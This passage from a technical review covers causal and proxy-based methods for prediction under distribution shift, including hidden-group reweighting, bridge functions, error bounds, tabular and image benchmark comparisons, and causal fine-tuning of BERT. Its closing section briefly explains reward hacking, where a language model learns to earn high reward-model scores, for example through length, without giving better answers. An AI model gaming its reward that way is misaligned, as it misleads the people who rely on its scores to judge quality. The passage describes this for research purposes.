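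They also trained five methods on three nested sets of features: those clearly known to cause the label, those that at least arguably cause it, and all available features. The table shows average accuracy in new domains. XGBoost, which builds an ensemble of decision trees, and the neural network use ordinary training.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
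| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest changes accuracy by −1.2 to +1.9 points and lowers it for three of the five methods. The strictly causal set was chosen conservatively and probably omits some real parents. The larger set may therefore help by restoring those parents rather than by supplying proxies for U, but the data are consistent with both explanations.

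These are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, so part of the gap between methods could reflect poor settings. After a proper hyperparameter search on five of the data sets, the neural network reached 80.9% in new domains, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. Reddy and colleagues also report that accuracy rises with within-domain information minus the unused part. This only weakly supports their theory, because the difference makes up most of I(Y; Ŷ), which is bound to be high for an accurate model. Their clearest evidence for proxies is a simulation with a known graph, where adding proxies for U steadily reduced the error.

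### Reweighting hidden groups

If U takes only a few values, we can think of it as dividing the population into hidden groups. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, study the case where the groups are the same everywhere but their sizes differ. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. Because everything is stable within a group, Bayes' rule gives

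Q(Y | x) ∝ Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) P(u | x) Q(u)/P(u).

Suppose 10% of patients at the training hospital belong to group A and the rest to group B, while at the new hospital 90% belong to A. At the training hospital, 20% of patients with a certain X-ray belong to A. A patient with this X-ray has an 80% chance of being ill if they are in A and a 10% chance if they are in B, so the probability of illness at the training hospital is 24%. At the new one, the weight on A rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and the weight on B falls from 0.8 to 0.8/9 = 0.09. The probability that the patient is in A is then 95%, and the probability of illness is 77%.

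We can estimate the new group sizes from unlabelled X-rays. If a visible feature occurs in 80% of group A's images, 20% of group B's and 74% of the new hospital's, then A must make up 90% of the new hospital's patients.

All this requires knowing how the groups behave, but even the training data has no group labels. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover the groups using two extra variables. One is a proxy W, such as the region where a patient lives, which may reflect income. The other is a "concept" C, such as a physician's summary, through which X affects Y. The graph has arrows from U to W, X, C and Y, and the chain X → C → Y.

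The method fixes a value c of the concept and tabulates how often each value of X occurs with each value of W. It then makes a second table that counts only cases with a given label y. Within group u, the second table equals the first multiplied by P(y | c, u). These multipliers are the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the two tables, and the eigenvectors give P(W | u). The method recovers the groups in an unknown order, but this doesn't matter because the formula sums over them.

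The method needs the following conditions:

- W must be independent of X, C and Y given U, and X may affect Y only through C, apart from their common dependence on U.
- U must have no more values than X and W have, and the groups must differ enough in all the observed variables.
- Every group in the new domain must also occur in training.

Since U is hidden, these conditions are mostly untestable. They are also why the method needs both extra variables, since it can't determine the groups if either one is missing.

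In a simulation, one group grew from 10% of the data to 90%. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Method | AUROC in the new domain |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.33 |
| Label-shift weighting | 0.68 |
| Autoencoder without the graph | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder with the graph | 0.81 |
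| Reweighting with U observed | 0.92 |
| Training on labelled data from the new domain | 0.92 |

The formula worked almost perfectly when U was known, so the remaining gap comes from estimating U. The two standard corrections didn't help, and one did worse than guessing. The data were designed so that X reveals neither U nor Y exactly. If X revealed U, P(Y | X) would be the same in both domains and no correction would be needed. With a very noisy proxy, the eigenvalue method did worse than ERM.

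*Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) applies the same reweighting to a mixture of experts. The model has one small network for each value of U and a gate that estimates the probability of each value from the input. Only the gate needs to change in a new domain.

### Predicting without recovering the confounder

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating U. They look for a "bridge" function of the proxy whose average gives the expected label. With several training domains and no concept, the bridge m(w, x) must satisfy

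E[Y | x, domain e] = Σ_w m(w, x) P(w | x, domain e)

in every training domain e. In a new domain, the method averages the same function over the proxies observed there. It can work because, once the bridge gives the right expected label for each value of U, it also does so for any mixture of those values.

In the numerical example with W = U + N_W, the function m(w, x) = x + 2w is a bridge. Its average over W at U = 4 is x + 8, which is correct. But x + 2w + (w² − 5) is also a bridge for the training data, because W² averages 5 in both training domains. At U = 4, W² averages 17, so the second bridge overestimates the label by 12. Tsai and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every value of U in the new domain also occurs in training.

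If U and W are discrete, the bridge is identifiable when the number of training domains and the number of proxy values are each at least the number of values of U, and the domains and proxies meet some conditions on how they vary. If U is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general, even when they cover its whole range. Tsai and colleagues show this with an angle u whose density in domain r is (1 + cos(ru))/2π. An error of cos((k + 1)u) in the bridge averages to zero in domains 1 to k, so it can't be detected from those domains, but it shifts the expected label by 1/2 in domain k + 1. Smoothness assumptions can limit such errors, but Tsai and colleagues leave that analysis to later work.

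On three simulated tasks with a two-valued U and three training domains, the method scored 0.88, 0.93 and 0.86. ERM on the pooled data scored 0.80, 0.89 and 0.85, and models trained on the new domain scored 0.94, 0.94 and 0.89.

The test on chest X-rays had mixed results. The task was to predict whether the radiologist reported no abnormality. Tsai and colleagues resampled the data so that the label was associated with the patient's sex, then changed that association in the new domain. They used age as the proxy. With the radiology report as the concept, adaptation recovered much of the lost accuracy. But the labels come from those reports, so a hospital with reports for its new patients could extract the labels and train on them directly. Without the concept, and with two similar training domains, the method did no better than comparable models that did not use the new domain. Tsai and colleagues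 suggest that the domains may have been too few or too similar for the amount of noise.

A proxy may also fail to distinguish some values of U. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inspector who rates drone manufacturers but gives the same rating to some whose quality differs. The paper groups values of U that the proxy doesn't distinguish, and proves that the predictor is still identifiable if the training domains mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. This requires less of the proxy, but it also assumes that the differences relevant to the label show up between groups. If two kinds of drone get the same rating but fly at different speeds, the predictor can still fail on a new manufacturer that makes them in a different ratio. The paper also proposes a method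 for choosing which domains to collect proxies from, and reports lower errors than earlier methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

### Bounding the error in a new domain

The graph and the data may still limit a classifier's error in a new domain when they don't determine it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) bounds this error using a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks the mechanisms that may differ between domains. The tight upper bound is the largest error the classifier has in the new domain under any causal model that agrees with the diagram and reproduces the training distributions.

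In the earlier example S → Y → Z, S agrees with the label 75% of the time, half the labels are positive, and only the mechanism of Z can change. Among the domains that fit this graph, a classifier that answers "positive" only if S and Z are both 1 does worst when Z is 0 for every positive example and 1 for every negative one. It then misses all the positives and is wrong about the quarter of negatives where S = 1, so its error is 50% + 12.5% = 62.5%. A classifier that uses only S has an error of 25% in every domain.

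To compute such bounds for larger graphs, Jalaldoust and colleagues simplify the hidden noise. If X and Y are binary and X → Y, Y can respond to X by only four rules: always 0, always 1, copy X, or reverse X. Any causal model of the pair is then equivalent to a table of eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of X and a rule. A hidden confounder makes the rule depend on X. If two domains share the mechanism of Y, the four rules have the same overall probabilities in both. The worst case is the largest error over all tables that satisfy these constraints.

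With images, there are too many rules to handle, so the Neural-TR algorithm represents each mechanism with a neural network. Domains that share a mechanism share its network. The algorithm uses gradient steps to search for networks that fit the training data while making the classifier's error in the new domain as large as possible.

One of their simulations has ten causes of the label, an unstable variable W and an effect Z. Z equals the label 90% of the time and W otherwise. Predicting from the causes alone gives a 20% error in every domain, while predicting from Z gives errors of 3% to 5% in the three domains shown, so here too a stable effect of the label predicts it better than its recorded causes do. Neural-TR gives a worst-case error of about 5% for Z, but the error would be 10% if W always differed from the label, which the stated mechanisms allow. The theorem concerns the true maximum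 error, and a gradient search may stop before reaching it, so a reported bound can be too low.

### Causal Robust Optimization

Neural-TR evaluates a given classifier. Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) uses it to train one:

1. Start with a random classifier and use Neural-TR to find the domain where it does worst.
2. Generate data from that domain and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimize its largest error over all the data sets in the collection.
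4. Find the worst domain for the new classifier, and stop if its error there is hardly larger than its largest error in the collection. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and exact optimization, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error given the graph and the training distributions.

CRO was tested on Colored MNIST with the usual two training domains. The first generated data set linked green almost perfectly to one label, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next worst domain reversed that link, and the classifier's error there was close to 100%. After training on both data sets, the classifier ignored colour and used the digit. Its worst-case error was then about 25%, the same as for a classifier trained on grey digits. The estimated worst-case errors were 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for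 IRM.

As the paper points out, the comparison isn't fair, because CRO received a graph in which only the mechanism for colour could change. The other methods had to infer this from two domains. The result shows that the procedure can make good use of a correct graph.

The test also doesn't include a shift in a hidden confounder, which would make the bound much less helpful. If a hidden confounder U affects both X and Y and its distribution changes, the selection diagram must mark the mechanisms for both X and Y as changeable. With no other variables, the training data then don't limit the relationship between X and Y in the new domain, so the bound on the error is 100%. A useful bound needs more information. For example, if proxies show that a classifier errs on 5% of one hidden group and 40% of another, its error can't exceed 40% in any domain made up of those two groups.

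### When the new value of U never occurred in training

Both the reweighting formula and the bridge function assume that the new domain contains no new values of U. The example with U = 4 violates this assumption, yet the predictor that used the mean of X had an error of 1. It succeeded because the label depended linearly on U, which we couldn't have confirmed from the two training domains.

If the effect were U³/2 instead of 2U, the training data would look identical, because both formulas give 4 at U = 2 and −4 at U = −2. The same is true if the effect is 2U between −2 and 2 and levels off outside that range. The table gives errors at U = 4. The last column is for a model that keeps the slope of +1 and estimates the intercept from ten labelled examples in the new domain.

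| Effect of U on Y | Pooled line | Flexible pooled model | Causal slope alone | X and the domain's mean | Slope +1 and ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2U | 6.12 | 17 | 65 | 1 | 1.1 |
| U³/2 | 659 | 785 | 1,025 | 577 | 1.1 |
| Levels off at 4 and −4 | 9.32 | 1 | 17 | 17 | 1.1 |

Training data and unlabelled inputs from the new domain are not enough to determine which row applies. If the effect levels off, adjusting for the domain's mean does more harm than pooling. Reddy and colleagues show a linear regression succeeding with little overlap between domains, but they present it as motivation and list methods for limited overlap as an open problem. So the objection is correct for methods without labels from the new domain, unless someone can justify an assumption about the shape of the effect.

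How much the change matters depends on whether the developer can detect it in advance. In the example, X averages −4 in the new domain, far from the training averages of −2 and 2, so a check on unlabelled inputs would give a warning. Checking a proxy for U can also reveal the change. Such checks miss a new value of U that leaves the distributions of X and W unchanged. They can also raise a false alarm if X shifts for another reason, such as a recalibrated instrument.

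The last column suggests that the invariant slope is better used together with labels from the new domain. Because the slope is the same in every domain, the new labels only have to determine the intercept, and ten are enough to bring the error within 10% of the minimum in every row. A developer who expects new values of U may therefore gain more from a few such labels than from another training domain. This also assumes that U shifts the label without changing its slope on X. If U changed the slope too, the labels would have to determine both.

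## Do causal features predict better on real data?

So far they have not. In comparisons on tabular data sets, models that use every available feature predict at least as well in new domains as models that use only the likely causes of the label, and usually better. This may be because the lists of causes are incomplete or because real domains seldom differ enough for causal features to help, and there is evidence for both explanations. Many benchmarks also can't show whether a model relies on spurious features, because the spurious association still holds in their test domains.

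### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with its own domains. Fourteen come from TableShift, the benchmark that Reddy and colleagues also used. For each task they sorted the features by their relation to the label, after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner.

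A feature counts as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. The arguably causal set contains all of these features, plus those that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and those whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain. A feature is anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the label.

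One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with domains defined by race. It has 25 features, two of which are not in any of the table's groups.

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal only | 13 | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care and others |
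| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack, stroke, current health insurance |

The strict list omits obesity, a well-known risk factor, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get covered.

Nastl and Hardt accept that their strict sets of causal features may miss parents of the label. For predicting death in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features count as causal, and 1,445 as at least arguably causal. For sepsis, 39 of the 40 features are at least arguably causal, so comparing this larger causal set with the full set on that task reveals little.

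### Models, tuning and the shift gap

Nastl and Hardt trained three kinds of boosted tree ensemble and six kinds of neural network, along with methods such as group DRO, DANN and CORAL. They also ran five causal methods, including IRM, IB-IRM and REx, the approach that includes VREx. The methods that compare domains need at least two large training domains, which only eight of the tasks have. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

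Nastl and Hardt gave each method 50 trials to find good settings and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. A developer could do the same, whereas Kaur and colleagues tuned on images that resembled the test domain. For their main comparison, however, Nastl and Hardt report the best out-of-domain accuracy that any method reached with each feature set. A developer couldn't know in advance which method that would be, though choosing it this way favours every feature set in the same way.

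They also measure the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domains. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% has a gap of −5 points. A gap near zero can indicate robustness, but a model that always gives the same answer may also have one.

### All features won

On all 16 tasks, the full feature set gave the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new one. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the strictly causal set on every task. The advantage varied widely. Out-of-domain accuracies differ by only about one percentage point in the diabetes plots, even counting a model that always predicts the most common label, but span about 20 points in the income plots.

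On seven tasks, the models with strictly causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The chosen causes were weak predictors on those tasks, but the results give little evidence about whether the relationship between the causes and the label was stable.

Causal features did not give a smaller shift gap overall. The full set had a significantly smaller gap on seven tasks, while the strictly causal set had a smaller gap only for hospital deaths, where its model predicted the most common label. The full and arguably causal sets had indistinguishable gaps on 15 tasks.

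Five tasks have anti-causal features. Models using only these features did not differ significantly from a constant prediction within the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones raised out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks. A causal graph can produce this pattern, though Nastl and Hardt find it astounding. In the earlier chain from smoking to cancer to chest pain, pain alone was an unstable predictor, but pain and smoking together were a stable one.

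The causal training methods also did no better than a standard model with arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models using the strict set and those using the larger one. They may have found representations similar to the hand-picked sets, or they may just have been weak predictors.

Algorithms that search for causes automatically seldom found any. Invariant causal prediction returned parents of the label on one of six tasks, FCI on one of 14, and PC, an older algorithm that infers arrows from independence tests, on four of 14. For unemployment, PC selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, but weeks worked is more likely a result of unemployment than a cause. None of the selected sets predicted better than the arguably causal features.

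### Could misclassified features explain the result?

To check this, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for every task. Almost no subset significantly beat the full set.

The exceptions all came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every random subset that did better lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly, so dropping a cause helped here.

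These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature decided the outcome. But they can't account for a causal parent that nobody recorded, and random subsets of several thousand features cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

Nastl and Hardt say their findings "don't contradict the theory". They think real tabular data are unlikely to meet the assumptions of the minimax result, such as a complete record of the label's parents. They put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods to produce real data sets where the methods succeed. As candidates, they suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside the hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

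Causal effects can also differ between places. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. A causal graph represents this difference as an arrow from the domain to the label.

Nastl and Hardt offer one reason why using all the features might work. They argue that if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the features. Suppose 60% of people with certain features have the label, so the best guess for them is "yes". Counting all of these people twice leaves the share at 60%, and the best guess stays the same. Counting twice only those without the label lowers the share to 43%, and the best guess becomes "no".

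### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, answered with evidence from Nastl and Hardt's own appendix, which reports each feature's concept shift. They looked at income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks where they saw the largest advantage for the full feature set.

Nastl and Hardt had classed many of the features with the largest concept shift as causal or arguably causal. These include place of birth and race for predicting income, and age and difficulty seeing for predicting health coverage. Many non-causal features showed little or no shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders, and that the full feature set predicted better because it included stable non-causal features.

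A third possibility is that the appendix compares the label with one feature at a time. In the theory, the label's distribution is stable given all its parents together, so a true parent considered alone can show concept shift because another parent has changed. In the earlier example where age and smoking both cause a disease, smokers are at higher risk in a hospital with older patients, even if smokers of the same age have the same risk in every hospital. Stability alone doesn't make a feature useful, since a feature unrelated to the label in every domain also has zero concept shift.

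To show when causal features win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. They trained linear regressions with s = 1 and tested them with s = 1 and s = −1. The model with all the features was better when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x was better when s changed sign.

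If x and the components of r are independent, each component of r has variance 1, and the squares of the coefficients in b add up to 1, then the model with only x has a mean squared error of 1 + s² and the model with everything has 1 + (1 − s)². At s = 1 these are 2 and 1, and at s = −1 they are 2 and 5. They are equal at s = 1/2, so in this example the causal model has the lower error once the association falls below half its training strength.

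The equation doesn't quite represent the case it is meant to show. As a structural assignment, it makes r a cause of the label y and then changes y's mechanism. In a spurious association, r would be something like an effect of y, as in the earlier toxin and symptom example.

Machlanski and colleagues concede that a larger set of features is more likely to include stable ones, that dropping the label's effects can discard important information, and that a causal predictor may not be the better choice when the shift is small. They also say that researchers can rarely claim to have recorded every cause. According to both papers, then, the assumptions behind the causal guarantee failed on these data.

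Their remaining objection is that Nastl and Hardt should have tested whether features were stable before including them. Such a test requires data from several domains, and it would change the advice from keeping the causes to keeping whatever is stable. Invariant causal prediction already uses a test like this, but it seldom returned any causal parents on these tasks.

### Earlier and later comparisons of training methods

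Research on images had already reached a similar result for training methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven data sets and, initially, nine algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. When carefully implemented, ERM matched or beat the best results on all seven data sets.

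WILDS, released in 2021, contains ten data sets, including satellite images, tissue slides and online comments. Models lost substantial accuracy in new domains, even those trained with methods that had done well on synthetic tasks.

DomainBed usually starts from a network pretrained to classify a large set of labelled images, and this pretraining can leak information about the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several new domains. It includes new leaderboards for algorithms rerun this way.

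*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends the approach to models that combine several types of input. It compares nine methods across six data sets and six combinations of input types, using the same networks, data splits and tuning rules throughout. It also tests corrupted and missing inputs. According to the paper, most of the gains reported before DomainBed came from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

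### Accuracy on the line

ERM's success fits a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers train many models on the same data and plot each model's accuracy in the training domains against its accuracy in a new domain, the points often lie close to a rising line. When they do, improving accuracy in the training domains usually improves it in the new domain too. Many researchers took this as evidence that spurious features do little harm in practice.

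The formal definition first converts each accuracy with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. The pattern holds if there are a number a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model f,

|Φ⁻¹(training-domain accuracy of f) − a Φ⁻¹(new-domain accuracy of f)| ≤ ε.

With a = 2 and no tolerance, a model with 84% accuracy in the training domains has 69% in the new domain, and a model with 98% has 84%. If a is negative, the line slopes downwards, so the models that do best in the training domains do worst in the new one.

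### Benchmarks that never break the spurious association

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern is stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about the models. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A data set that still shows the pattern is therefore unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features.

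Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo had stated a condition of this kind earlier, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024). In the new domain, the association between the non-causal features and the label must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

A small model shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label Y be 1 or −1. Given the label, let S and Z be independent normal variables with variance 1. S averages Y in every domain, while Z averages Y in training and νY in the new domain. A classifier that predicts the sign of S + wZ is right with probability

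Φ((1 + νw)/√(1 + w²)).

The fraction is the classifier's signal divided by its noise. Setting w = 0 ignores the spurious feature, and w = 1 gives the best accuracy in training.

| Weight w on Z | Training domain | New domain, ν = 0.8 | New domain, ν = 0 | New domain, ν = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 76% | 50% |

At ν = 0.8 the association is weaker, but models that use Z more still do better in both domains. A benchmark with this shift would favour ERM. At ν = 0 and ν = −1 the order reverses. The classifier that ignores Z beats the one with w = 1 once ν falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If ν stays at 1 and Z becomes noisier instead, the classifier that ignores Z does better once Z's variance exceeds 3.

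Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the data sets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS show accuracy on the line. They list the few that don't, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an association which used to hold.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a model for detecting collapsed lungs to illustrate what the common benchmarks miss. Many of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. A benchmark would need to include patients with a collapsed lung and no tube to expose this. Adding data from a second hospital wouldn't help if that hospital also takes its X-rays after treatment.

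Nastl and Hardt's tasks have a similar weakness, because on every task the feature set that was most accurate in training was also the most accurate in the new domain. Their result is good evidence about the shifts in those data sets, but it can't show how the same models would perform if a spurious association reversed.

Whether such a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on what the developer wants to know. If the new hospitals differ from the old ones in the same ways that the benchmark's hospitals differ from each other, its scores are informative, and ERM may be the right choice. Selecting only data sets that break the pattern would test invariance methods fairly, but it wouldn't show how often harmful shifts occur. *Accuracy on the wrong line* also shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the pattern, so a broken pattern needs interpretation.

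### Subsets where better models do worse

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall even when many of its examples don't follow that trend. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding these examples.

They first train a large and varied population of models on the training domains, between 710 and 4,200 per data set. They then record which models classify each new-domain example correctly. For a chosen subset size, OODSelect looks for the examples that make the correlation between training-domain accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible. Trying every subset would take too long, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

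correlation + λ (chosen size − sum of the weights)².

The table shows the largest reported subsets with a correlation below −0.3. VLCS contains object photographs from four collections, and Camelyon contains tissue slides from several hospitals, two of which were tested separately.

| Data set | Examples in the new domain | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
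| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole new domain and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. For Terra Incognita, which uses the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues, it is 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000 photographs. The bobcats in that subset are often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tend to be in the middle of a daylight picture.

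### Could the selection itself create the effect?

OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so finding one among the models used in the search proves little. With thousands of examples to choose from, it could pick those that the better models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by using one group of models to choose the subset and another to measure the correlation. The correlation is still negative in the second group, though weaker when the two groups have different architectures. In random subsets, it is strongly positive.

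This rules out the simplest artefact. If better models were at least as likely as worse ones to be right on every example, a subset could show a negative correlation among new models only by chance. There is no similar check with new images, so the method finds a pattern in these data sets but doesn't predict which future images will follow that pattern.

The subset sizes are easy to misread. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs and two models, one with 70% accuracy in the training domain and one with 90%.

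| Photographs | Number | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Stronger model does better | 250 | 150 | 225 |
| Stronger model does worse | 150 | 105 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 855 | 900 |
| All except the 250 | 750 | 705 | 675 |

The stronger model is more accurate over the whole set, at 90% against 85.5%, but less accurate once the 250 photographs that favour it are removed, at 90% against 94%. The ranking therefore reverses on a subset with 75% of the photographs, although the stronger model does worse on only 15% of them. Similarly, better models may do worse on far fewer than 77% of the chest X-rays. A correlation also measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far.

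Wrong labels could produce a genuine inversion without any spurious feature. In a two-class task, a model that is right 90% of the time matches a wrong label 10% of the time, and a model that is right 60% of the time matches it 40% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation by showing that the examples misclassified most often have a correlation near zero. But nearly every model fails on those examples, so the models' accuracies on them can't differ much. The test also doesn't measure how many wrong labels OODSelect's own subsets contain.

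Knowing what the subsets have in common would help settle this. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than chance would explain, even though the method selects each one separately. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images have the tag "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full set, while the share with no finding hardly changes. That difference is modest for images that should share a spurious feature. Descriptions generated by language and vision models, such as "extreme weather conditions", were not reliable enough to identify the features either.

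The inversion did not appear in vision-language models that classified the images without training on the task. On the selected subsets, their correlations ranged from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for Camelyon. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models may have seen all of the public images during pretraining, or none of them. In either case, the split between training domains and new domain does not have the same meaning as it does for the other models.

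## Do causal graphs help with language models and reward models?

Causal graphs help in small experiments, though simpler methods without a graph often achieve much of the same gain. Developers first train a language model on a large body of general text (pretraining), then on a smaller data set for a particular task (fine-tuning). The fine-tuning data can introduce new spurious features. For example, if most reviews that mention Amazon in that data are positive, a sentiment classifier can learn to treat "Amazon" as praise.

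### Causal fine-tuning

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, start from a graph in which the text X influences the label Y and a hidden U influences both. A new domain changes how U affects the text. Ordinary training learns

P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, u) P(u | X),

and the second factor changes with the domain. Yu and colleagues instead aim for P(Y | do(X)), the distribution of the label if someone had chosen the text without regard to U. This replaces P(u | X) with P(u), which they assume is the same everywhere. They present it as a cautious default for an unknown domain.

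The data don't identify P(Y | do(X)) without further assumptions, so the method, CFT, splits the text's representation into stable causes of the label, S, and surface features, Z. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model alongside the fine-tuned one and assumes that the factors common to both are S. Training makes the two copies' estimates of S agree, and an extra term stops both estimates from becoming constant. Z comes from the word vectors in the model's first layer. The graph allows a hidden cause to affect both Z and the label, but Z can affect the label only through S.

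The classifier takes S and Z as inputs. To make a prediction, CFT keeps the text's own S, substitutes Z from other texts in the batch 20 times, and averages the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 90% chance of being positive with an Amazon tag and 50% with a Yelp tag. If half the texts in the batch have each tag, the final prediction is about 70% whichever tag the review has.

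Yu and colleagues tested this on BERT, the 2018 language model that Veitch and colleagues also used. They added an artificial cue to Amazon and Yelp reviews, either by altering stop words (such as "the") or by adding a tag that named the website. The cue matched the label 90% of the time in training and less often in the new domains. Weight averaging, in the fourth column, averages the network's weights from several points in training and uses no graph. The scores are F1, which is close to accuracy here because the two classes are the same size.

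| Cue | Agreement in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight averaging | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words, Yelp | 90% | 92.9 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Stop words, Yelp | 10% | 49.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Stop words, Amazon | 10% | 49.3 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| Website tag | 90% | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Website tag | 50% | 64.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Website tag | 10% | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

CFT beats ordinary fine-tuning by 7 to 11 points when the cue reverses, but weight averaging does better on the stop words. When Yu and colleagues made the stop-word cue four and eight times as strong, CFT came out ahead, but by at most 1.3 points.

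The scores fall in almost a straight line as the cue becomes less reliable, so we can estimate each method's accuracy on reviews with a misleading website tag. Ordinary fine-tuning gets about 31% of these right, weight averaging 42% and CFT 44%. CFT therefore still follows a misleading tag more often than not. A version that predicts from S alone fell from 91.1 to 42.3 between the first and last website tests, so the learned S must contain much of the cue.

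The comparison between the two copies matters. When Yu and colleagues gave the method two identical copies, its score with the reversed tag was 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. They also report that the method and ordinary fine-tuning become indistinguishable with enough training data.

### Preferences and artefacts

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers train it on pairs of answers where an annotator has chosen the better one, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

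P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then train a language model to produce answers that score highly.

This second step creates its own distribution shift. If the answers annotators preferred tended to be longer, the reward model may score longer answers higher, and the language model then learns to write longer answers than the annotators ever saw. Getting a high score without giving a better answer is called reward hacking.

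In the causal graph, S is how well an answer meets the prompt, Z is an artefact such as length or bold type, and Y is the annotator's choice. S influences Y. Z may be associated with Y only because good answers in the data happen to be long. But annotators may also like length itself, in which case there is an arrow from Z to Y.

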